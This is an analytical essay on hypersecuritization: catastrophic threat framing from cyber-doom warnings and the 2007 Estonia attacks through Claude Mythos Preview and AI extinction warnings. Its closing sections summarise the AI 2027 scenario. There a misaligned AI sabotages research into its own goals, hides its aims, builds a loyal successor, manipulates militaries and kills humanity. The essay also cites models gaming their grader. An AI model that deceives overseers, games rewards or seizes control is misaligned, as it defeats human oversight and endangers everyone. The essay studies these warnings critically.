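# Hypersecuritization: catastrophic threat framing from cybersecurity to AI

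## What hypersecuritization means

Hypersecuritization is a term from security studies, the part of international relations that deals with threats and defence. It means warning of a disaster that would strike suddenly, spread from one part of society to the next and exceed anything in the historical record, and asking for protective measures before it happens. Barry Buzan, a founder of the Copenhagen School of security studies, introduced the word in 2004 with a slightly different meaning. The current sense dates from 2009, when Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum used it in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* to analyse warnings about computer networks. Both senses extend an older idea, securitization.

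### Securitization

For a long time scholars took security to mean the military defence of a state. In the 1980s many of them wanted to widen the term to include poverty, migration or the environment. Ole Wæver, Buzan's colleague at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, thought that if security also included welfare, identity and clean water, it would end up covering everything anyone considers good, and nobody could say what sets a security problem apart from any other. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), he proposed looking instead at what people do when they use the word "security".

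Wæver borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences carry out an action. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding, or names a ship, changes something by saying it. Wæver counted calling something a security problem among these speech acts. An official who describes a development this way moves it into a special category, and so claims a right to use whatever means will stop it.

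Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built a full theory on this in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Britain's path to the 2003 Iraq war illustrates its parts. A *securitizing actor*, here the prime minister, Tony Blair, claims that a *referent object* needs protection. Here that object was Britain and its allies, but in other cases it might be an industry, a religious community, an animal species or the planet's climate. The *existential threat* is whatever the actor presents as endangering the object's survival, such as Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. The *extraordinary measures* are the response, in this case an invasion. An *audience* has to accept both the threat and the response, and until it does, the actor has only made a *securitizing move*. Stritzel (2007) quotes a definition from Buzan and Wæver that roughly describes securitization as a successful speech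 act. Through it, a political community comes to a shared understanding that something threatens the existence of a thing it values and calls for urgent, exceptional action.

The audience is the least worked-out part of the theory. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka complain in *'Securitization' revisited* (2016) that the founders gave only vague criteria for telling when an audience has accepted a move, and that there is often more than one audience. They take an example from the political scientist Paul Roe's work on Iraq. Blair never won the moral support of the British public, but Parliament formally agreed, and that was enough to go to war. So anyone who says that a warning "succeeded" should specify which audience accepted it.

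Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also arranged public issues along a spectrum. At one end are *nonpoliticized* issues, which the state leaves alone and nobody debates. *Politicized* issues are part of public policy, so governments make decisions about them and spend money on them. *Securitized* issues are no longer subject to ordinary debate, and officials deal with them quickly, sometimes breaking rules that would otherwise bind them. Hansen and Nissenbaum found the first category practically empty, since the state regulates almost everything in some way. They redefined it to hold issues that attract little political or media attention and that officials manage through consensus and technical rules. This change gives technical administration its own place on the spectrum, which they need for their discussion of the role of experts.

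An issue's position on the spectrum has little to do with how many people it kills. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on the theory, compares traffic accidents with terrorism. Traffic accidents kill far more people every year, but societies accept them as a given. Since September 11, 2001, terrorism has been used to justify surveillance programmes, the suspension of civil rights and a series of wars.

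Wæver was wary of securitization for this reason. Rulers can use it to take control of an issue, and his main case was communist Eastern Europe, where governments treated almost any contact between their societies and the West as a danger to the state. His remedy was "less security, more politics". This is usually called *desecuritization*, which means moving an issue out of emergency politics and back into ordinary public debate. On his reading, Western politicians who pursued détente were desecuritizing by trying to take away the Eastern regimes' excuses for repression. In his view, the revolutions of 1989 came when the speech act failed because the regimes' own elites had lost confidence and nobody would step forward to call the country to order.

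Some critics dispute that desecuritization is the better outcome. They argue that the climate crisis is dire enough to deserve securitizing, because nothing less will mobilize the resources. Scholars also use "desecuritization" in more than one sense. In *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), Hansen sorted the applied studies into four forms, each of which raises its own political questions.

Securitization theory has no method for determining whether a threat is real. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter, explain that scholars who use the theory set aside whether migration, for example, objectively endangers anyone, and study how people come to see it as a threat. People can come to believe in a threat that doesn't exist, as when George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held a usable stock of weapons of mass destruction. Hardly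 anyone securitizes traffic deaths, although they are real. A scholar who identifies a warning as a securitizing move learns how the speaker presents a danger and what the speaker wants permission to do about it, but needs separate evidence to determine whether the danger exists.

### From exaggeration to the shape of the scenario

In his 2004 book *The United States and the Great Powers*, Buzan defined hypersecuritization as "a tendency both to exaggerate threats and to resort to excessive countermeasures". By this definition, it is a matter of degree, with more alarm and more reaction than the threat deserves.

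Hansen and Nissenbaum wanted to remove the word "exaggerate" from the definition for two reasons. First, given the neutrality just described, an analyst would have to know a threat's true size to call it exaggerated, and the theory gives no way to measure that. Second, people apply the label to warnings that fail to convince, so it reflects the audience's reaction more than how the warning was built, and a definition meant to pick out a distinctive kind of warning can't depend on that reaction.

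Hansen and Nissenbaum replaced the exaggeration in Buzan's definition of hypersecuritization with a description of the threat scenario. They don't discuss the drawbacks of this change. Their definition also drops Buzan's second element, excessive countermeasures, so a speaker can hypersecuritize while asking for something modest. The word also stops being a criticism, because a warning that fits the description could turn out to be entirely correct.

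Hypersecuritization scenarios begin with a cascade, in which one severe harm leads to another. For example, damage to a computer network brings down electricity and payments, then transport, then the armed forces that rely on all of them. The cascade matters politically because few people would accept emergency powers to protect a network alone, but they might to protect the economy or the state. By describing a cascade, a speaker can connect the network to these more persuasive referent objects. In 1998, however, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde considered the Pentagon's warnings about hacking and declined to treat cybersecurity as a sector of its own, because they judged that it had "no cascading effects on other security issues".

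In Hansen and Nissenbaum's account, hypersecuritization differs from "mere" securitization in the speed of the harms, which arrive almost at once and interlock. Engineers could isolate the first failure in a slow cascade before it caused the second, but an instantaneous cascade leaves no time for that. Any defence must therefore already be in place, which gives the speaker a reason to demand action now.

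The scenario also has no precedent of its magnitude, so speakers use analogies to other historical events, most famously the "electronic Pearl Harbor". This part of the definition depends on a fact about the world, since somebody has to check that the disaster hasn't occurred, although the definition is otherwise meant to avoid relying on such facts. Every securitization involves some "if-then" reasoning about the future, but in most cases the speaker also cites a past event to show how grave the threat is. Without such an event, the speaker has to argue almost entirely from what might happen.

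A warning about an enormous disaster that has never happened is easy to dismiss as exaggeration. But nobody can show that the disaster is impossible, and if the dismissal is wrong, the harm would be enormous. Describing a bigger disaster doesn't solve the problem, because it makes sceptics more doubtful and worried listeners more afraid. Waiting doesn't settle much either, because twenty quiet years would be unsurprising whether the threat was imaginary or real but rare.

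### Nuclear war and environmental decline

Cold War deterrence also depended on imagining a catastrophe that never took place, an exchange of nuclear missiles. Hansen and Nissenbaum distinguish the nuclear case from the digital one because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already happened. Two bombs were a limited basis for imagining a war fought with thousands, but they gave speaker and audience a shared precedent, and nobody had to be persuaded that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city. People who warn of digital catastrophe have no comparable event to point to.

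Environmental warnings resemble warnings of digital collapse more closely in some respects. Both describe a threat to a whole system, and both treat the loss as permanent, like the extinction of a species. But environmental damage usually builds up gradually until it reaches a threshold and accelerates, which leaves more room for politics along the way. It is also much easier to picture. A campaigner can show melting ice or a forest killed by acid rain, but a failing network has no distinctive appearance, and the predicted digital catastrophe hasn't occurred, so there are no photographs of it.

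In a footnote the authors add pandemics, which share the speed of the cyber scenario but which they judged easier to contain within parts of the globe. They wrote this a decade before Covid-19, and the judgement looks less secure now. The footnote does show that they didn't reserve the concept for cybersecurity. They say that other sectors may contain the same forms, and claim only that the forms are especially striking in cybersecurity and combine there in a distinctive way.

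### What makes the scenario believable

A story about an unprecedented disaster needs support from somewhere, and Hansen and Nissenbaum describe two companion forms that supply it.

They call one of these *everyday security practices*. Governments and companies draw on ordinary people's experience, partly to get them to protect their own computers and partly to make the large disaster scenario plausible. One exercise by the American research organization RAND imagined Russians looting Western banks electronically, which sounds much less far-fetched to someone whose credit card number a thief has just used. Even people without computers have such experiences. In June 2007 a server failure at the Danish Medicines Agency, which routed prescriptions from doctors to pharmacies, left 20,000 Danes without their medication.

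Nuclear warnings could not appeal to daily life in this way, because nuclear war meant the end of everyday life and nobody had experienced a small version of it at home. Environmental warnings come closer, but a frequent flyer does not feel the harm from a flight as directly as a bank customer feels a theft. The appeal to daily life also changes what officials expect of citizens. Someone who carelessly downloads infected software may give an attacker a machine to use against others, so citizens become both partners in defence and possible sources of danger. FBI officials even suggested that computer owners should need a licence, as drivers do.

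Experiencing card fraud is weaker evidence for the catastrophic scenario than it feels. The victim learns very little about whether power, banking and transport could fail together in an afternoon, which is the part of the scenario that needs evidence.

The other companion form is *technification*, which presents an issue as a matter for technical experts and therefore as politically neutral. Cybersecurity is easy to present this way because the subject is hard to learn, methods of attack change quickly, and companies and armed forces keep much of what they know secret. Since the disaster is also hypothetical, the public can't check the warning against experience and has to trust somebody else's judgment. This makes computer scientists securitizing actors, with an advantage over politicians, who always appear to have an agenda. Computer scientists disagree about which attacks are likely,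 but outsiders mostly learn from these disputes that the experts are withholding a lot of information.

Experts can be right about how a network might fail, but the decisions that follow, such as how much privacy to give up for protection, are still political. Technification makes those decisions look like engineering questions. Hansen and Nissenbaum therefore describe a double move out of politics, into security and into technical expertise. They also warn against mistaking technification for desecuritization. If a government moves an issue from its generals to its engineers, the emergency language may fade, but the public is no closer to debating the issue.

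Environmental science also has experts and forecasts, but its audience expects to understand more of the argument than cybersecurity's does, and repeated public fights over the evidence have led people to see some environmental experts as political actors. Hansen and Nissenbaum attribute the difference to how each field's public regards its experts, and say it could change.

### Scale, and the difference between a threat and a risk

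Hypersecuritization is easy to confuse with *macrosecuritization*, a term that Buzan and Wæver developed in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) for securitization above what the Copenhagen School called the middle level of world politics. The school had concentrated on the middle level, where states and similar groups treat each other as threats. Securitization is *national* when the survival or safety of one state is at stake, usually against a rival. Much securitization happens at the middle level because rivals are easy to present as dangerous, while a speaker who claims to defend all of humanity has trouble finding a responsive audience.

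Macrosecuritization concerns the scale of what needs protection, whereas hypersecuritization concerns how the disaster is said to unfold, and either can occur without the other. A warning that hackers could shut down one country's power, hospitals and banks within an hour is hypersecuritization on a national scale. A warning that slow warming endangers the whole planet has the larger scale but not the sudden cascade, while some warnings that AI could end humanity have both.

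Neither concept determines what sort of policy a speaker is asking for. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, separates two logics that the word "security" tends to blur. Under *threat logic*, the danger is a direct cause of harm, and the response is exceptional defence against it. Under *risk logic*, the danger lies in the conditions that make harm possible, and the response is long-term precaution. For example, a power company following threat logic would remove intruders from its network by any available means, while one following risk logic would replace its ageing software whether or not an intruder ever appeared. Corry argues that risk logic is a distinct kind of politics with its own dangers, and that scholars who call it securitization lose the precision of the original theory.

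Wæver had run into the same difficulty in 1995. Security in the classical sense is a contest of wills, in which one side tries to force something on another. Wæver drew on Buzan's observation that environmental harm is mostly unintentional. He thought this made the harm no less serious, but hard to describe in terms of attack and defence.

The two logics may be harder to separate in practice than Corry suggests. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), Methmann and Rothe examined how people talk about climate change and found a lot of apocalyptic imagery but few exceptional measures. Most of the response was risk management. They argue that the imagery still matters because macrosecuritization makes this routine management look legitimate. Hansen and Nissenbaum noticed that the catastrophic futures they described overlapped with theories of risk, but set this aside because policymakers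 in their field spoke of security. Their concept can therefore identify a hypersecuritizing warning, but it doesn't indicate whether the warning will lead to emergency powers or new safety standards.

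## Cyber disaster warnings and the 2007 attacks on Estonia

In 1998 the Copenhagen School judged that hacking had no cascading effects on other security issues. By 2009 Hansen and Nissenbaum considered that judgement out of date. They pointed to new institutions as evidence that officials had successfully securitized cybersecurity. In 1996 President Clinton set up a commission on protecting critical infrastructure, and cybersecurity later became prominent in the Department of Homeland Security. President Bush issued a National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace in 2003, and NATO backed a cyber defence centre in Estonia in 2008.

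These institutions are evidence that officials took the warnings seriously, but not that anyone had accepted emergency measures. Clinton's commission was already two years old when the 1998 book came out, and governments set up commissions and write strategies for many issues that stay within ordinary politics.

### How the disaster scenario took shape

Warnings of a cyber disaster began with computer scientists. In 1991 the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, an American expert body, published *Computers at Risk*. The board opened its overview with "We are at risk" and listed what depended on computers, including power, aviation, finance and medical records. It thought a future terrorist might do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". The board attributed the absence of such an attack to luck, which it expected to run out soon. It also complained that few people outside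 the profession had ever dealt with a security incident, so most had trouble taking the danger seriously.

Much of the overview dealt with more ordinary concerns. The board worried about poor design, weak quality control and accidents as well as attackers, and careful engineering can reduce all of these dangers. The board thus mixed the risk logic and threat logic described in the previous section. Hansen and Nissenbaum describe "cyber security" as computer security plus securitization, and in 1991 the two were still easy to tell apart.

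Clinton's commission sorted the dangers into three levels, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace*. Local threats came from vandals and recreational hackers, shared threats from organized crime and industrial spies, and national threats from foreign governments or terrorists. Most of the activity so far had been local, but the commission was most concerned about national threats.

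RAND described threats at the national level in a 1996 exercise called "The Day After... in Cyberspace II". Besides the electronic bank robberies mentioned earlier, the scenario included viruses that crashed planes and trains, power failures at airbases, faulty cash machines and news broadcasts, and manipulation of the stock market. Hansen and Nissenbaum note how easily the list moves between private and military losses. Bank theft and an enemy attack that grounds an air force thus become parts of one threat.

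In 2002 the board that had written *Computers at Risk* complained, in a report subtitled *Pay Now or Pay Later*, that security practice had barely changed. The Bush administration's 2003 strategy explained that damage to a network could cause physical damage because computers controlled transformers, trains, pipeline pumps and chemical vats. The administration conceded that no large-scale attack had taken place, but cautioned against being "too sanguine". Its proposals were mild. It considered private companies best placed to respond, told the federal government to stay out of homes and small businesses, and asked each American to secure their own part of the network.

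By 2003, officials had most of the elements of hypersecuritization in place. The cascade was the least developed. The passages that Hansen and Nissenbaum quote mostly list disasters side by side, with no account of how one failure would cause the next. Hansen and Nissenbaum accept that the attacks need not be directly connected, and argue that their size and simultaneity would produce the cascade. That may be right, but it is an assumption about how societies break down, and the 2007 attacks on Estonia offered the first well-known chance to examine it.

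### Estonia, April and May 2007

The dispute began when Estonian authorities decided to move a monument to the Soviet dead of the Second World War from a park in central Tallinn to a military cemetery further out. Many ethnic Estonians saw the monument as a relic of occupation, while much of the ethnic Russian minority saw its removal as a threat to their place in the country. Large demonstrations led to 1,300 arrests, 100 injuries and one death.

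The conflict then spread online. Attackers sent websites so much traffic from many machines that ordinary visitors couldn't get through, a method called distributed denial of service. They brought down the sites of the president, parliament, several government agencies, news media and the two largest banks. Vandals also posted a forged apology from the prime minister and added a Hitler moustache to his photograph.

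Estonian officials described the 2007 attacks in terms of war and terrorism. The defence minister spoke of "a national security situation", and the chairman of the country's cyber-defence committee called the attacks "a kind of terrorism". Linnar Viik, a government IT consultant, said the attackers were trying to send Estonia "back to the Stone Age". Ene Ergma, the speaker of parliament, compared the attacks to a nuclear explosion (Lawson 2011, *Beyond Cyber-Doom*). The *New York Times* called the episode "the first real war in cyberspace".

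These claims were more persuasive in Estonia than they might have been elsewhere. Its government and companies had promoted the country as "E-stonia", a digital leader that had left its Soviet past behind, so an attack on its websites could be seen as an attack on its independence. The attacks also kept people from banking, following the news and contacting public offices, which readers abroad did online too.

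Hansen and Nissenbaum call the securitization only partly successful. To call the attacks a war, Estonia needed to identify an enemy state, and it couldn't. Estonian officials said they had traced part of the first wave to internet addresses in President Putin's administration. Russian officials replied that hackers could have used those addresses to damage relations between the two countries. The second wave came through botnets, which are networks of infected computers, usually used without their owners' knowledge. These computers were reportedly in about 50 countries. Nobody produced accepted evidence that the Russian state was responsible, and NATO and the EU avoided endorsing that accusation.

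The attacks also did too little damage to count as a cyber disaster. The attackers didn't penetrate the systems that run electricity, finance or traffic, either because they couldn't or didn't want to. The *Daily Mail* remarked that "in Estonia no one died". Lawson cites Ottis, a scientist who worked at the NATO-backed centre that the attacks had prompted, and who described their immediate effects as "minimal" or "nonexistent". More dramatic accounts have survived. Olteanu (2024) writes in *The Copenhagen School's widening security theory in relation to cybersecurity* that the attacks completely shut down the infrastructure of the entire government.

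The press accepted the word "war", but Estonia's most important audience, its NATO allies, did not treat the attacks as one. They did not invoke Article 5, the treaty clause under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Estonia's defence minister complained that NATO did not define cyberattacks as clear military action. But the allies sent specialist teams and accepted a new defence task. Over the following year, NATO adopted a cyber defence policy, created an authority to manage it and supported the new centre in Tallinn. It had mainly protected its own encrypted communications until then, and now began to deal with its members' open networks.

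Hansen and Nissenbaum think older American scenarios of digital disaster helped make the attacks on Estonia seem like a serious security threat. Journalists and officials already knew what such a disaster was supposed to look like, so they could treat a modest attack as a preview of it, and the attack then made the scenario seem more likely. The attacks were weak evidence for the scenario, because they showed that angry people could disrupt websites across a country but included no example of one system's failure bringing down the next.

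Calling the attackers terrorists also did political harm, because the government's account in the international press never included the grievances of Estonia's Russian speakers. Burton and Lain (2020), in *Desecuritising cybersecurity*, similarly see the attacks as part of a conflict between identity groups, which Estonian leaders presented as a "blockade" of the nation.

### Would society collapse?

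Lawson questions whether a mass failure of infrastructure would lead to economic or social collapse, as "cyber-doom" scenarios assume. He takes the term from Myriam Dunn Cavelty, and his examples of such scenarios include a 2010 book in which Richard Clarke and Robert Knake imagine an attack that wrecks or disrupts all American infrastructure in fifteen minutes. For the sake of argument, Lawson grants that hackers could cause a mass failure.

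His main comparison is with the air power theorists of the years between the world wars, who also believed that modern societies were so interdependent that a sudden blow would cause panic and paralysis. When blackouts in New York in the 1930s caused little disorder, they answered that a deliberate attack would be different. The bombing in the Second World War killed and destroyed on an enormous scale, but most survivors didn't panic, and Britain, Germany and Italy all increased their electricity generation during the war. In Hiroshima, people restored power to some areas within a day.

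Later disasters fit the pattern. On September 11, 2001, nearly half a million people left Lower Manhattan in an unplanned evacuation. The blackout of August 2003 cut power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada for two days and cost $4 billion to $10 billion. New Yorkers directed traffic themselves, and crime didn't rise. After Hurricane Katrina, disaster researchers found more cooperation than looting.

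These cases are good evidence against the idea that people stop coping when infrastructure fails. They are weaker evidence about the full scenario, because in most of them one city or system failed while others kept working and could send help. Hypersecuritization describes a disaster without those limits, and no historical case can rule that out. But air power theorists also argued that earlier disasters did not test their scenario, a deliberate attack, and they turned out to be wrong when such attacks came. That is some reason to doubt the cyber scenario too. Johansmeyer (2025), who comes from the insurance industry, studied past blackouts and found growing evidence that fears of unrest after one caused by a cyberattack may be misplaced.

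Lawson also argues that the scenarios distort policy by leading officials to think of cybersecurity as war and turn to the armed forces, although most incidents are crime, espionage or protest. He worries that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, could encourage other states to militarize the internet, and that its attacks could harm bystanders. He cites the US military's takedown of a jihadist forum, which also damaged unrelated websites and undermined an American intelligence operation. Some of the other harms he describes are forecasts, so they need the same scrutiny as the scenarios he criticizes. He still wants governments to prepare for cyberattacks, by planning for resilience and relying more on people's ability to organize themselves.

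*Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says more bluntly that warning of imminent catastrophe may have been reasonable 22 years earlier, "but no longer". Lacy and Prince, in *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity* (2018), agree that scholars should first challenge inflated warnings, but they also worry about experts who overlook real weaknesses. Borrowing from the sociologist Ulrich Beck, they call this "organized irresponsibility", in which governments, companies and researchers settle among themselves what counts as safe.

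Two of their examples are quite mundane. In 2016 thieves tried to transfer $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank, which had no firewall and used second-hand $10 switches to connect to the global payment network. In 2017 ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, led to 6,900 cancelled appointments in Britain's National Health Service, where hospitals hadn't followed security recommendations. Neither case was a cascading catastrophe, but both show a gap in Hansen and Nissenbaum's account. It mostly treats technification as a way to lend authority to alarming claims, but experts can also use that authority to reassure people who ought to be worried.

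Lacy and Prince also use "hypersecuritization" in a sense close to Buzan's original one. The older meaning has persisted, perhaps because critics want a word for warnings they think are overblown.

### Is cybersecurity a sector, and should it stay one?

Olteanu rejects Hansen and Nissenbaum's claim that cybersecurity deserves its own sector, alongside the military, political, economic, societal and environmental ones. He points out that governments have also built institutions around terrorism, yet nobody calls terrorism a sector. He also finds no referent object that belongs to cybersecurity alone. Online banking is part of economic security, and classified networks are part of military and political security. In his reading, Estonian leaders securitized Russia, an existing threat using a new method of attack.

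Hansen and Nissenbaum could accept most of this, since they never said networks matter apart from states and economies. If Olteanu is right that cybersecurity runs through all five sectors, that also counts against the 1998 claim that it had no effect on other security issues. Buzan himself said in a 2018 interview that there is "absolutely nothing set in stone about sectors". The dispute is mostly about how to organize the theory. Hypersecuritization can describe a warning whichever side is right.

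Burton and Lain discuss three ways to desecuritize an issue, all suggested earlier by the Copenhagen School. Officials could avoid security language from the start, but it is too late to do that for cybersecurity. They could avoid security dilemmas, in which one state's defensive measures look like preparations for attack and provoke a response. Or they could return the issue to normal politics by giving more responsibility to police, civilian agencies and companies, and by preparing for failures with measures such as paper ballots. Burton and Lain expect resistance because frightening warnings help companies sell products and military and intelligence agencies gain influence.

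They also compare cyberattacks with Covid-19, which had killed over a million people by late 2020, while they could find one death that seemed to result from a cyberattack, at a German hospital. The comparison helps in judging present harm but can't refute a warning about a future event. Their practical proposals don't depend on the comparison, because backups and recovery plans are worth having even if the catastrophe never comes. It is less certain that these proposals would desecuritize the issue, since handing it to civilian specialists could turn out to be technification.

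Hansen and Nissenbaum admit a Western-liberal bias, because most of their material comes from the United States and their case study concerns an appeal to Western allies. In China, Belarus or Burma, governments treated open communication as a threat to the regime. Hansen and Nissenbaum expected catastrophe, daily experience and expertise to matter there too, but in different forms. A theory based on public speech is also hard to apply to people who can't safely describe what threatens them.

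### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would misuse them, and wrote that the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organizations, so they could repair their software before such abilities spread.

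This announcement was a securitizing move with only some of the marks of hypersecuritization as Hansen and Nissenbaum define it. No published study seems to have applied the term to the announcement, so this comparison is new. Much as the 1991 board had done, Anthropic listed banking, medical records, logistics and power grids among the things that depend on vulnerable software. It insisted on acting now because it expected other developers to have similar models soon. But it didn't describe a failure in one system spreading to the others within minutes. It also relied on precedent, citing past attacks on hospitals and energy systems and a rough estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime losses, and predicted more frequent and more destructive versions of known attacks.

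Technification is much easier to see. Anthropic couldn't publish the details of unrepaired flaws without helping attackers, so outsiders had to trust a company that was also selling the model. Some readily accepted the warning. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Others wavered. Wiblin made an alarmed video about the model, then, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put himself at "50/50" on that question.

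Outsiders could partly test Anthropic's claims, unlike the 1991 warning. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model was a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving quickly. Tom Quinn, reporting on the evaluation, noted that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

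Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it (turning it into a working attack), two skills that the announcement had treated together. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

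The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Records of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. In curl, which is heavily checked open-source software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI still concluded that the abilities weren't just hype, and that wide access would probably force organizations to repair software much faster.

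The review therefore supports the warning about what the model can do, at least for exploitation. It doesn't establish how much damage attackers would cause with it, and Lawson's evidence about resilience is relevant to that question. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) gives a more specific reason for concern. The company estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had so far fixed 75. Many reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The company gave the familiar advice to install updates faster, keep good logs and require more than a password to log in.

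The restrictions soon became more routine. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it introduced three tiers of access to its most capable models for qualified security professionals. This looks more like a licensing system than an emergency measure, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

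## Warnings that AI could end humanity

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview concerned more frequent and more destructive versions of attacks that had already happened. Other people have warned that AI could kill everyone. Two of the best-known of these warnings are a single sentence from 2023 and a long scenario from 2025. No scholar seems to have described either one as hypersecuritization, so applying Hansen and Nissenbaum's definition to them is new.

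### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and put this risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.

The Center kept the statement short to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show them how many others shared that concern. Some experts would probably not have signed a longer statement, because people who fear extinction disagree about how it would happen.

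Because the statement is so short, it has few of the marks of hypersecuritization. It is a macrosecuritizing move, because it presents humanity as under threat. But the signatories don't describe a chain of events that would lead to extinction or say how long it would take. They also ask for very little, since a government can make something a priority without breaking any rules.

AI has caused no comparable disaster, so Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, drew on disasters that people remember. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed, and he pointed out that the public hadn't been thinking about pandemics before Covid-19. He added that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce nuclear risks, so his nuclear analogy supports diplomacy at least as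 much as emergency powers.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, so each model helps build the next. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal a model called Agent-2. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are working at about 50 times the speed of human thought, and the company makes a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. But Agent-4 is *misaligned*, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. They trained it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks. Except in a few areas where they could check the answers, they couldn't reward honesty without also rewarding the appearance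 of honesty.

The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research into its own goals. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the model. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote two endings from this point, and humans stay in control in one of them.

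In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and the successor wins the trust of the company, the government and the armed forces. It persuades American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. By the end of 2028 new factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared one, but the AIs design it to pursue their own goals. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

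The scenario clearly describes something unprecedented. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare their task to predicting a third world war, but say theirs is "an even larger departure from past case studies". It is less clear whether the scenario contains a cascade. The AI gains control of a company, then a government, an army and an economy, so the danger spreads from one sector to the next. But almost nothing breaks down along the way, and by 2029 most diseases have cures and poverty has ended. The harm comes all at once at the end, whereas in a cyber scenario each failure causes another.

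In AI 2027, people lose control of AI gradually and are then killed suddenly. December 2027 is probably the last month in which they could have kept control, about two and a half years before they die. They have much more time to respond than people do in cyber scenarios, but the AI conceals its goals until resistance is useless. In both kinds of scenario, people who wait for proof act too late.

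Hansen and Nissenbaum found that everyday experiences such as card fraud made cyber disasters more believable. "AI 2027" (Kokotajlo et al.) relies on laboratory findings instead. During one training run, for example, OpenAI's models cheated the system that graded them and wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. This is good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but much weaker evidence that an AI could deceive two governments for years.

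In the story, the people who warned about AI have become "the butt of jokes" by 2028 because their predicted disasters never came, and the public trusts the AI more with every quiet week. Anyone who accepts the scenario therefore can't take much comfort from a few quiet years. The earlier steps are easier to check because they have dates and numbers. Kokotajlo and his co-authors based them partly on measurements by the evaluator METR, which found that the length of coding tasks AI could handle had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since then. This trend makes it more plausible that AI programming will be automated, but it is little evidence of whether such systems would turn on people.

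Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A vague forecast is more likely to come true, but he thinks a specific one is useful even if it is improbable. Each added step makes the whole story less likely, although it may make it more vivid. The co-authors considered their forecast much less grounded after 2026, and thought AI's advance from skilled programmer to superhuman at everything could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. They called 2027 the most likely single year for such AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

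Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes the last step. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that extinction by bioweapon is "far from the slam-dunk" that the story makes it, and asks what would happen if both sides had powerful AI. He wants individuals to have AI that is loyal to them and runs on their own machines. Kokotajlo answered in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. They disagree mostly about whether people would have trustworthy AI to defend themselves with. If Buterin is right, the story might end in a long struggle, which would still be terrible but would lack the suddenness of hypersecuritization.

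Kokotajlo and his co-authors also deny that they are urging anything. They describe their aim as "predictive accuracy" and recommend neither ending as a plan, though they think slowing down is the better choice. A reader can still reasonably treat the scenario as a securitizing move, but must mostly infer the request for extraordinary measures.

### Gradual catastrophe

Many warnings about AI don't involve a sudden takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, in which an abrupt event kills everyone or permanently cripples civilization, from accumulative risks, in which smaller harms weaken society until something triggers a collapse.

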